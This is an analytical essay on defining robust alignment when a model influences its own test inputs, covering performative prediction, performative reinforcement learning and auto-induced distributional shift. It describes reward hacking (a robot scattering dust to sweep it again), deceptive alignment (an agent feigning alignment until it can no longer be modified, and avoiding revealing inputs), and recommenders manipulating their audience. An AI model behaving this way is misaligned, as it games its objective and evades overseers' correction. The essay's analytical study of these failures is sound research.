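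### A cleaning robot in one room and in ten

Suppose the dust-scattering robot from the 2019 paper spends ten steps in a single dusty room. At each step it can sweep, scatter the dust it has collected, or wait. The base objective gives one point for every step that ends with a clean floor. The robot's mesa-objective gives one point for every sweep of a dusty floor. Training contained only dusty floors, where sweeping is the best action under both objectives.

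An aligned robot, whose mesa-objective is the same as the base objective, sweeps once and then waits, so the floor is clean at the end of all ten steps. Its inputs are one dusty floor and nine clean ones.

The trained robot sweeps, scatters the dust, sweeps again, and so on. Only five of its steps end with a clean floor, and half of its inputs are dusty. By its mesa-objective it has done well, with five points against the one point that the aligned robot's behaviour would have earned. (This assumes the robot doesn't know when the ten steps end. If it did, it would have nothing to gain by scattering dust on the last one.)

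The trained robot always acts in line with the base objective on dusty floors and never does on clean floors, so its share A(θ, P) is the proportion of dusty floors in P.

| Inputs used for the test | Dusty floors | Share on which the trained robot acts as the base objective recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Its own inputs, one room | 50% | 50% |
| The aligned robot's inputs, one room | 10% | 10% |
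| Its own inputs, ten dusty rooms | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, suppose the building has ten dusty rooms and moving to the next room takes no extra time. Scattering dust would use up a step, so the robot does better by its mesa-objective if it moves on after each sweep. It sweeps ten dusty floors in ten steps and gets a perfect score. It would still scatter dust on a clean floor, but it doesn't come across one. If the run lasts twenty steps, the dusty rooms run out halfway and the robot goes back to scattering and sweeping. Over the whole run it meets fifteen dusty floors and five clean ones, and its score falls to 75%.

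The table counts recommended actions, but comparing the two objectives' scores would give a stranger result. Hubinger and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Ibarz and others that plots the true reward against a learned reward on the same trajectories. A steadily rising relationship is treated as a sign of alignment. On the trained robot's run in one room, every sweep earns one point from both objectives and every scattering earns nothing from either. The scores match at every step, even though half the steps end with a dusty floor. On the aligned robot's run, they differ when it waits on a clean floor, which earns a point from the base objective and nothing from the mesa-objective. The trained robot never waits on a clean floor, so its run contains no evidence of this difference.

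### What follows from the example

An agent can avoid the inputs that would expose it, even if it isn't trying to. The robot in ten rooms moves on because that is the quickest way to find more dust. It earns the full base reward and its behaviour fits the intended goal, so it shows no goal misgeneralization in that building by either Langosco's or Shah's definition, although the same robot does in the single room.

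Avoidance could also be deliberate. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that can go to corner A or corner B in each of five runs. The base objective is to reach A, but the agent's objective is for as many runs as possible to end at B. Its developers can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later, and they will give it the base objective if it has gone to B. If the agent goes to B in the first run, only that run ends at B. If it goes to A twice and then to B, three runs do. An agent that understood this would act as if it were aligned until nobody could modify it any more, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. If such an agent could influence its own inputs, it would also have a reason to avoid situations that might reveal its objective.

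The dependence can also work the other way, with an agent bringing about the inputs that expose its flaws. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world, Monster Gridworld, where it got +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. If the agent was carrying a shield, a collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. During training, each episode lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which did include times without monsters, fixed the problem.

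The rules were the same in training and testing. The only difference was that the agent ran for longer and succeeded at the first part of its task, destroying the monsters. An agent unable to destroy the monsters would have met few situations without them, so its habit of collecting shields would have done it less harm.

Two agents in the same building can also meet different inputs, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose a second robot has the right objective but is a little clumsy. In the ten-room building it sweeps the first room, waits there for eight steps and knocks dust onto the floor on the last step. It has acted as the base objective recommends on 90% of its own inputs, compared with 100% for the dust-scattering robot. Ranking the robots by these scores would put the worse one first, because the clumsy robot acted correctly eight of the nine times it met a clean floor,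 while the dust-scattering robot would get every clean floor wrong.

### Terms that define each other

The word "circular" can refer to several different problems, and the plainest is a pair of terms that rely on each other for their meaning. Hubinger's 2020 definitions contained an example for a short time. They used *intent alignment* for a property of agents and *outer alignment* for a property of objectives. A reader asked what it meant for an objective to be aligned with humans, and Hubinger changed the wording in response. The two definitions then amounted to this:

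- An agent is intent aligned if its behavioural objective is outer aligned.
- An objective is outer aligned if all the models that do optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are intent aligned.

A commenter noticed that each term now depended on the other. Substituting one definition into the other gives the rule that an agent is intent aligned if every model that performs optimally on its behavioural objective is intent aligned. This rule is consistent with calling every agent intent aligned, and also with calling none of them intent aligned, as long as each objective has some model that performs optimally on it. The definitions therefore do not determine whether any given agent is intent aligned.

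The entry on definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions for a definition that introduces a new term. It should not let anyone establish new facts about other things, such as the moon, and it should determine how to use the term. The two 2020 definitions fail the second condition. Hubinger repaired them by defining an agent as intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would take no actions that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. This definition relies on human judgement, which is vague but is not itself defined in terms of intent alignment.

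A definition can refer to itself without this problem. The encyclopedia's example is the definition of powers in arithmetic:

m⁰ = 1, mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m

The second equation defines one power in terms of another, but each use lowers the exponent until the first equation applies. Mutual definitions can work too. The online post *when are circular definitions a problem* compares them to pairs of equations. The equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 define x and y in terms of each other, and the only solution is x = 6 and y = 3. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 contain the same information twice, so they don't determine x and y. According to the post, the same thing goes wrong when a landlord defines a big dog as one that isn't small and a small dog as one that isn't big. By this standard, the problem with the 2020 wording was that its two definitions together carried too little information, which was a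 result of the circularity.

### A test that depends on the thing tested

The circle in A(θ, D(θ)) is of a different sort. The parameters θ appear twice, as x does in x · x, but the calculation for a fixed model still has a definite order. We deploy the model, record its inputs, check whether it did what the base objective recommends on each one, and take the average. For the trained robot in one room, the result is 50%. If the environment is random, the average covers many possible runs, but it is still a single number. No step requires knowing already whether the robot is robustly aligned.

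The definition therefore meets the encyclopedia entry's stricter condition, *eliminability*, which requires that any statement containing the new term can be replaced by one without it. Once someone has set the share required to pass, "The robot is robustly aligned in this building" can be replaced by a statement about floors, actions and points.

Bertrand Russell held that definitions like this can hide a subtler circle. His *vicious-circle principle* rules out a collection whose members can be defined only in terms of the whole collection. He thought that calling someone a liar if all the propositions they assert are false breaks the principle, because "this person is a liar" is itself a proposition. The inputs a robot meets don't raise this problem, because they are dusty and clean floors, which can be described without mentioning alignment, the robot's score or the set of all its inputs.

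### Loops through the verdict or the next model

A system's test result may never settle if it affects what the system does next. Suppose each working day starts with dusty floors and lasts ten steps, and every evening an inspector passes a robot if it acted as the base objective recommends on at least 90% of that day's inputs. The company sends robots that fail to a building with ten dusty rooms, where there is plenty to clean, and robots that pass to a single room. The trained robot scores 100% in the ten rooms and passes. It then goes to the single room, scores 50% and fails, which sends it back to the ten rooms. The verdict alternates for as long as the company follows this rule, although the robot never changes.

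Now suppose the company reverses the rule, giving the ten rooms to robots that pass and the single room to robots that fail. The trained robot then keeps whichever verdict it starts with, because either verdict is consistent with the evidence that verdict produces. An aligned robot passes every day under either rule.

The encyclopedia entry defines a predicate G with the same three kinds of case. G applies to Socrates, to Plato if G applies to Plato, and to Aristotle if G does not apply to Aristotle. Socrates is a settled case, like the aligned robot. Assuming either answer about Plato leads back to that answer, as with the second company rule, while assuming either answer about Aristotle leads to the opposite answer, as with the first.

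Retraining creates a similar loop, in which the data that one model causes determine the next model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a small example in which a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½, and 0 if it is above ½. If the model starts by predicting 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining produces a model that predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining brings back the model that predicts 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No single prediction is the best one for the outcome it causes. Whether a consistent model exists depends on how the data respond to predictions, though they show that randomising among several models can restore stability.

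Other loops do settle. In Tree Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, the agent gets reward for chopping down trees and keeps learning in an environment that is never reset. The more trees are standing, the faster new ones grow. At first the agent acted at random and there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, until it had cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment. It then got almost no reward for a long time, during which it learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained. It ended up chopping sustainably, usually with six to nine trees standing. When the researchers removed the small chance of new trees growing on empty land, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. So a loop may reach a good steady state, reach a bad one or never settle, and the definition of alignment doesn't determine which.

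### Is only mutual definition a defect?

A definition is defective if it doesn't determine what the term applies to. Mutual definition of the 2020 kind fails directly in this way. A test that depends on the thing tested does not, because it gives an answer for every fixed model in every fixed place. A loop through the verdict or the next model may have no consistent answer, but the gap is then in the company's rule or the retraining procedure. For example, the robot has a score every day, even if no verdict would still be right after everyone had acted on it.

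One objection is that even mutual definition is not always a defect. Philosophers who hold the *revision theory* of definitions, which the encyclopedia entry describes, accept definitions like the one for G and treat them as rules for improving a guess. They start with any guess about who falls under G, apply the definition to get a new guess, and repeat. After the first step, Socrates is always in and everyone other than the three named philosophers is always out, so only Plato and Aristotle remain unsettled. The theory's supporters point out that truth behaves the same way. "What I am now saying is not true" has no stable truth value, but most sentences do, and people still use the word "true".

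This is a good reason not to reject definitions merely for being circular, but it doesn't justify the 2020 wording. A circular definition can be worth having if it settles many cases, and the 2020 wording settles none, so it has no counterpart to Socrates. If we first guess that every agent is intent aligned, the rule returns that guess, and if we first guess that none are, it returns that guess too.

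A more serious objection is that A(θ, D(θ)) is defective after all, because people want "robustly aligned" to describe a model. The trained robot has one set of parameters and one mesa-objective, yet it passes in ten rooms and fails in one. Calling it robustly aligned without mentioning a building therefore says nothing definite, so the definition fails the encyclopedia's condition that it fix the use of the term. The remark about distribution shift in the 2019 paper supports this objection. Hubinger and colleagues write that for a deceptively aligned system the underlying problem is the failure to align it in the first place, not the shift that reveals the failure. If that also applies to the cleaning robot, it was misaligned in the ten rooms all along, and a definition that passes it there is wrong.

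Part of this objection concerns an unspecified environment, not circularity. Whether the red-door agent passed also depended on the share q of unfamiliar mazes, even though the agent had no influence on q. In both cases, "robustly aligned" is ambiguous until the environment is stated, just as "fast enough" is ambiguous until the race is stated.

But stating the environment, even in full detail, doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The clumsy robot and the dust-scattering robot worked in the same building, and their scores still ranked them in the wrong order. In the red-door case, putting two agents in the same mazes was enough to give them the same test. Here it isn't, because each robot's actions change the conditions it is tested in.

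The real fault is that the score, though well defined, doesn't measure what people hoped it would, just as a school's average exam mark is a poor measure of its teaching if pupils choose their own questions. This doesn't make the definition circular. Someone who thinks a definition of alignment should capture what people mean by the word may still call the fault a defect of the definition, but this part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "defect". The practical question is whether a verdict on a model should carry over to places where the model has not yet worked. If it should, the definition has to use inputs that the agent cannot influence, score the agent's own inputs in some other way, or compare the two objectives directly.

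## Models that are optimal on the data they cause

Statistics has a close counterpart to the score A(θ, D(θ)), in which a model helps produce its own test. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical framework for models whose predictions influence the data. According to Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I promise" that performs an act instead of describing one.

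The framework gives exact definitions of a model that does well on the data it causes, and theorems on whether such a model exists, whether retraining leads to it and how good it is. It deals with prediction errors and does not address alignment.

### Performative risk, stability and optimality

The function that gives D(θ) for each θ is called the *distribution map*. In this framework D(θ) covers outcomes as well as inputs. A data point z is usually an input x together with an outcome y, so the map can describe changes in P(x), in P(y | x) or in both. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on z, its *performative risk* is

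PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here θ is both the model under test and the model that produces the test data. Perdomo and colleagues separate these roles with the *decoupled performative risk*, which is the loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ causes:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ′)]

This leads to two definitions of a best model:

- θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if it minimises DPR(θ, θ) over all θ.
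- θ_PS is *performatively stable* if it minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ) over all θ.

The model θ_PS is stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_PS caused. It is optimal if it does at least as well on that data as any other model would do on the data that other model would cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is therefore much easier to check. The bank can fit a new model to its current data and see whether it does better than the old one. To check optimality, the bank would need to know what data every other model would produce, and it can only observe this by deploying them.

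The distribution map assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times, regardless of which models were deployed before. This is a strong simplification, because a real bank's applicants may still be adapting to last year's model.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between the two definitions with a biased coin. Each flip comes with a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model forecasts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX, with θ between 0 and 1. The actual probability is

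P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's built-in bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between Y and the forecast.

Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. An engineer who studies the coin before any forecast influences it sees heads 70% of the time when X = 1, and so chooses θ = 0.2. But forecasting 70% raises the actual probability to 75%. If p is the actual probability of heads and f is the forecast, the average loss is

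p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The p(1 − p) term is the loss from the coin's randomness, which remains even with a perfect forecast. The (p − f)² term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The table gives both for flips with X = 1, and flips with X = −1 have the same losses by symmetry.

| Model | θ | Forecast | Actual probability | Randomness | Penalty for wrong forecast | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
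| Ignores its influence | 0.200 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.170 |

Only the stable model's forecast is correct. The optimal model's forecast is ten percentage points too high, but it has the lowest loss because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Relative to the stable model's loss, the error adds 0.010 and the reduced randomness subtracts 0.019.

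Retraining would replace the optimal model. An engineer who looked at the data this model produces would see heads 80% of the time, switch to θ = 0.3 and expect the loss to fall from 0.170 to 0.160. After the new model was deployed, the coin would become less predictable again, and the loss would be 0.175.

In general, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), so in this example they agree only when ε = 0. In other problems they can agree even if the model strongly influences the data. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) give the example of travel-time forecasts in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Say a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 12, but for each minute above 30 that an app forecasts, enough drivers choose another route to shorten the trip by half a minute. On rainy days, a forecast of 42 minutes would be wrong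 because the trip would take 36. A forecast of 38 would be exactly right, so it is stable, and it is also optimal because its loss is zero. The forecast can change the travel time, but there is no randomness for it to reduce.

### When repeated retraining converges

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version with unlimited data in each round:

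θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = arg min_φ E_{z∼D(θ_t)}[ℓ(z; φ)]

A stable model is one that G leaves unchanged. For the coin, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.25θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on, and each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable value. Retraining from the optimal value of 0.4 gives 0.3, then 0.275, and approaches the same stable value.

Their main theorem uses three quantities:

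- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models are a distance r apart in their parameters, the distributions they cause are at most εr apart. The measure for distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
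- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. As the parameters move away from the minimum, the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, so the loss is bowl-shaped with no flat floor.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see why, take two models θ and θ′. Retraining turns them into G(θ) and G(θ′). At G(θ′), the average loss on the data from θ′ has a slope of zero, because G(θ′) minimises it. The average loss on the data from θ may have some other slope at that point. But the two distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so this slope is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Strong convexity means that the slope is also at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to the minimum, which is G(θ). Putting these together gives

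‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

(This assumes the minimum is not at the edge of the allowed range, but the full proof covers that case too.) When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a process has a single fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. For the coin, εβ/γ is 0.25, the same factor by which the distance shrank.

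Every one of the conditions is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, then so is the outcome, and the best response is θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and the best response is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no strong convexity to keep the retrained model near the old one. Retraining can also fail for a smooth and strongly convex loss if ε is γ/β or more. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the same threshold applies to gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little in each round instead of refitting it completely.

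Perdomo and colleagues also tried retraining in a simulated lending market, using real credit records for 18,357 people. Simulated applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. The researchers assumed how applicants would behave, so the simulation is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about real borrowers.

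### When there is no stable model

A stable model need not exist, as in the earlier example where retraining alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. That example still has an optimal model, which predicts ½. Its squared loss is ¼ whichever outcome follows, and any other prediction has a larger loss on the outcome it causes.

No stable model exists here because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at ½. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model always exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, and the distribution map has some finite sensitivity ε. This ε can be arbitrarily large, but requiring it to be finite rules out jumps in the map.

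Jumps are common in practice because people often act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which used a model to predict which students would graduate and gave extra help to those with predictions below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

Even where a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, computing a stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for computing such equilibria.

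### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance between the two kinds of model. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. Then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

To prove the bound, let r be the distance between the two models. θ_PS has the lowest loss on the data it causes, so by strong convexity the loss of θ_PO on those data is higher by at least γr²/2. Switching to the data that θ_PO causes can lower the loss of θ_PO by at most Lεr. Since θ_PO is optimal on the data it causes, its loss there cannot exceed the loss of θ_PS on the data that θ_PS causes. Therefore Lεr must be at least γr²/2, which means that r is at most 2Lε/γ.

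The bound is reassuring if ε is tiny, but otherwise may be too loose to be useful. For the coin, L and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.5, which is half the range of θ. The actual distance is 0.133.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found an example in which the only stable model is also the worst. They state it as a formula, which can describe a bus company choosing a level of service θ between 0 and 10. The company's revenue is θz, where z is the demand per unit of service, and its costs are θ²/2. More service attracts more passengers, so z = 0.75θ.

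Suppose the company runs the full service of 10. Demand is 7.5 and profit is 75 − 50 = 25. An analyst who treats demand as fixed at 7.5 will find that a service level of 7.5 is best and predict a profit of 28.1. But when the company cuts its service to 7.5, demand falls to 5.6 and profit falls to 14.1. Repeating the analysis with the new demand gives a best service level of 5.6. Each cut is predicted to raise profit but lowers it, until the company runs no buses and earns nothing. This point is stable because with no demand there is no reason to run a bus.

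If we treat profit as negative loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The distance bound is 15, which doesn't help because the whole range is 10. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear only what they already think. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes the same comparison and explains that the data at a stable point don't show that the model is suboptimal, but another model may still have a smaller loss.

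### Stability for a mixture of models

When no single model is stable, a company can still achieve stability by choosing among several models at random. Farina and Perdomo define stability for a *mixture*, where the company draws a model from a fixed list for each prediction and the data depend on the model it drew. A mixture is stable to within a tolerance τ if no single replacement model could lower the average loss on the data the mixture causes by more than τ.

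They obtain such mixtures from online algorithms, which update a model after each new piece of data. In round t, the algorithm deploys θ_t and observes a data point z_t from D(θ_t). Its *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data:

Regret_T = Σ_t ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ_t ℓ(z_t; θ)

Regret is *sublinear* if Regret_T/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Farina and Perdomo prove that for any distribution map, including one with jumps, the mixture that gives equal weight to θ_1, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the random data. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm. A second version holds with high probability instead of on average, but adds an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

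The proof works because regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data for it. A population that responds to predictions cannot produce worse data than that. The only remaining term is the difference between the loss on the data point z_t and the average loss over D(θ_t), which is zero in expectation.

In the alternating example, if the company retrains only on the latest outcome, it predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and has a loss of 1 in every round. A constant prediction of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same outcomes, so regret grows by ¾ per round and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the company instead retrains on all the outcomes so far, it predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. The outcomes still alternate, half of them 1 and half 0, but the process converges in the sense that no single prediction does much better on them than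 the mixture does.

So the quantity that converges to zero is the most that anyone could gain by switching to one fixed model on the same data. The theorem doesn't show that the sequence of models converges or that the last model is stable. In the example, the predictions approach ½, but a company that always predicted ½ would see only the outcome 1 and retrain to predict 1. The theorem also doesn't show that the mixture is close to optimal, because the replacement model is evaluated on the mixture's data instead of the data it would cause itself. In this example, ½ happens to be optimal. Farina and Perdomo leave open which distribution maps make stability and optimality coincide.

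This method may need very many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/τ) for a model with d parameters and a convex loss, and prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is small. For a model with a million parameters, that is still over a million deployments. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of the models in this mixture into a single stable model. Randomising is therefore unnecessary under the conditions of the original convergence theorem.

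### Agents in environments that respond to their policy

Perdomo and colleagues point out that the same definitions can apply to an agent if z is a whole run, meaning the list of states it visited and actions it took. D(θ) is then the distribution of runs under the policy with parameters θ, and the dust that the cleaning robot scatters is part of its runs. The rules of the robot's world stay the same, though, and reinforcement learning for a fixed world already accounts for how actions affect later states.

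*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments whose rules change in response to the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once they know how self-driving cars drive. Let V(π′; π) be the total reward of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π; π), and stable if no π′ has V(π′; π) > V(π; π).

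Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, then a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ. Action b might be serving a family its favourite dish, which people enjoy more if they don't get it every day. With ε = 0.2, the best policy takes a with probability ¼ and earns 0.525 per step on average. But under that policy b pays 0.55 and a pays only 0.45, so an agent that learns from the data will drop a. Both actions then pay 0.5, and the agent keeps taking b. Always taking b is the only stable policy.

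Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution exists if rewards and transitions have finite sensitivity to the policy. They also prove that repeated retraining converges if the agent's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 for future rewards and a sensitivity of only 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, their condition requires a penalty weight of about two million, so the penalty would far outweigh the rewards. A smaller penalty may work in practice, since the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

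Later papers relaxed other parts of the setting. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), the environment adjusts to a new policy over several rounds instead of at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence results to a class of larger problems and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) targets the optimal policy directly. Its algorithm deploys slightly different policies and uses the resulting rewards to estimate which direction improves V(π; π), so the estimates include the environment's response. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but again only if a penalty term outweighs the environment's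 response.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners without such penalties, in settings where rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. In the paper's example, a self-driving car experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so careful driving looks safe and only slightly slow. If the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of it, which makes it much slower and removes some of the safety benefit.

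Newcomblike environments are named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if they expect the person to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. Taking one box gives an average reward of 10p, and taking both gives 5 + 10p. Taking both is therefore better by 5 for any fixed p, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which reaches its maximum of 10 when the agent always takes only the closed box.

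Bell and colleagues study a common kind of learner, which estimates the value of each action and increasingly takes the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if its estimates become accurate, it cannot converge to this policy. It can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best for an agent following that policy. For a single decision, this is the same as a performatively stable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, for a reward of 5.

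Some of these learners never converge. In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities and survives only if Death is in the other. Death knows the agent's probabilities and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest cannot converge, because it never divides its choices evenly. Learners that randomise more smoothly reliably converged in simulations of a similar problem, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a further problem in which even these learners fail to converge.

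These proofs cover simple learners that keep a value for each action. Bell and colleagues think most real situations depend only partly on the policy, and they suggest learning the value of whole policies to get around the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows up on their work with an agent that plans for the worst case in small Newcomb-like problems, so this work is still limited to toy examples.

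### What this means for alignment

The decoupled risk is the most useful idea to borrow. An alignment score can be defined in the same way, with A(θ, D(θ′)) measuring how aligned model θ is on the inputs that model θ′ produces. Anyone who reports an alignment score can then say which model produced the test inputs.

The convergence theorem is harder to apply. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and an agent that picks the best action by its own objective may act very differently after a tiny change in that objective, so its distribution map can jump. The theorem on mixtures allows jumps, but it requires an algorithm with sublinear regret, and the standard guarantees of sublinear regret assume convex losses.

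Stability depends on a model's loss, and a model can have a low loss while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, the agent that learned to go to red things instead of doors will reach a door every time in a building where the doors are the only red things. No other model can have a lower loss on these data, so retraining need not change the agent. It is stable, and even performatively optimal, although its mesa-objective would fail in a building with blue doors.

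A model can also be stable because acting on its wrong predictions makes them come true. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers default at a low interest rate and 95% default at a high one, and that a bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%. A model that predicts 10% is stable, and so is one that predicts 95%. If the bank starts with the second model, almost everyone defaults, and each round of retraining produces the same prediction.

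In this example, choosing the performatively optimal model would make matters worse. With squared loss, the risk of the 10% model is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the risk of the 95% model is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The model that ruins the borrowers has the lower risk because ruined borrowers are easier to predict. The bank could reasonably reply that accuracy was the wrong base objective because it wants loans repaid. Changing the objective to repayment would remove the reward for ruining borrowers, but it wouldn't guarantee a good stable model. The bus company's objective was its actual profit, and retraining still led it to run no buses.

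Retraining at least does not favor the 95% model. It treats each round's data as given, so a bank that starts with a prediction below 50% moves to 10% and stays there. A learner that compared models by their performative risk would choose 95% wherever it started.

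## When learners gain by changing their own inputs

A bank that retrains its model may ruin borrowers by accident, while one that picks the model with the lowest performative risk ruins them because that lowers its loss. Similarly, the steering program drove its kart off the track by mistake, but the cleaning robot scatters dust because it earns points for sweeping it up again. The direction of an accidental shift depends on how the environment happens to respond. When a shift raises the agent's score, the agent moves toward the inputs that score higher, and further training tends to strengthen the shift.

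### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues, who named auto-induced shift, were mainly concerned with the profitable kind. They distinguish three things that can be true of an incentive:

- It is *present* if the behaviour in question would raise the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
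- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some types of reader are easier to predict than others, a news recommender has an incentive to drive away the readers who are harder to predict. The incentive stays hidden if the algorithm learns only from whether each article gets a click, with no data on how the audience changes afterwards. A second procedure that compared several recommenders after a month of use could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not drive readers away, because learning which articles drive away which readers may be too hard, or because making better predictions improves its results more.

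A hidden incentive still exists, since the scoring rule rewards the behaviour. An engineer who changes only the learning algorithm can therefore change what the system does to its inputs. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, and that the choice of algorithm influences the means. Two systems trained on the same base objective can differ in whether they manipulate their audience.

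Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, so a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them, for instance by showing someone a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes as they are. Such a reward would give the system a reason to suppress changes that people reach for themselves.

### Two small tests

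A learner may ignore an incentive to change its environment only because it is too weak to find that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it. In each, the learner can do well now, or do better later by changing the environment. It passes if it keeps choosing to do well now.

In each round of the supervised test, the learner gets no input and predicts two random targets. Its predictions are ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both targets have a mean of zero. The second always has a variance of 1, while the first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and 0 in the other. If ŷ₂ is above 0.5, the first target will have zero variance in the next round.

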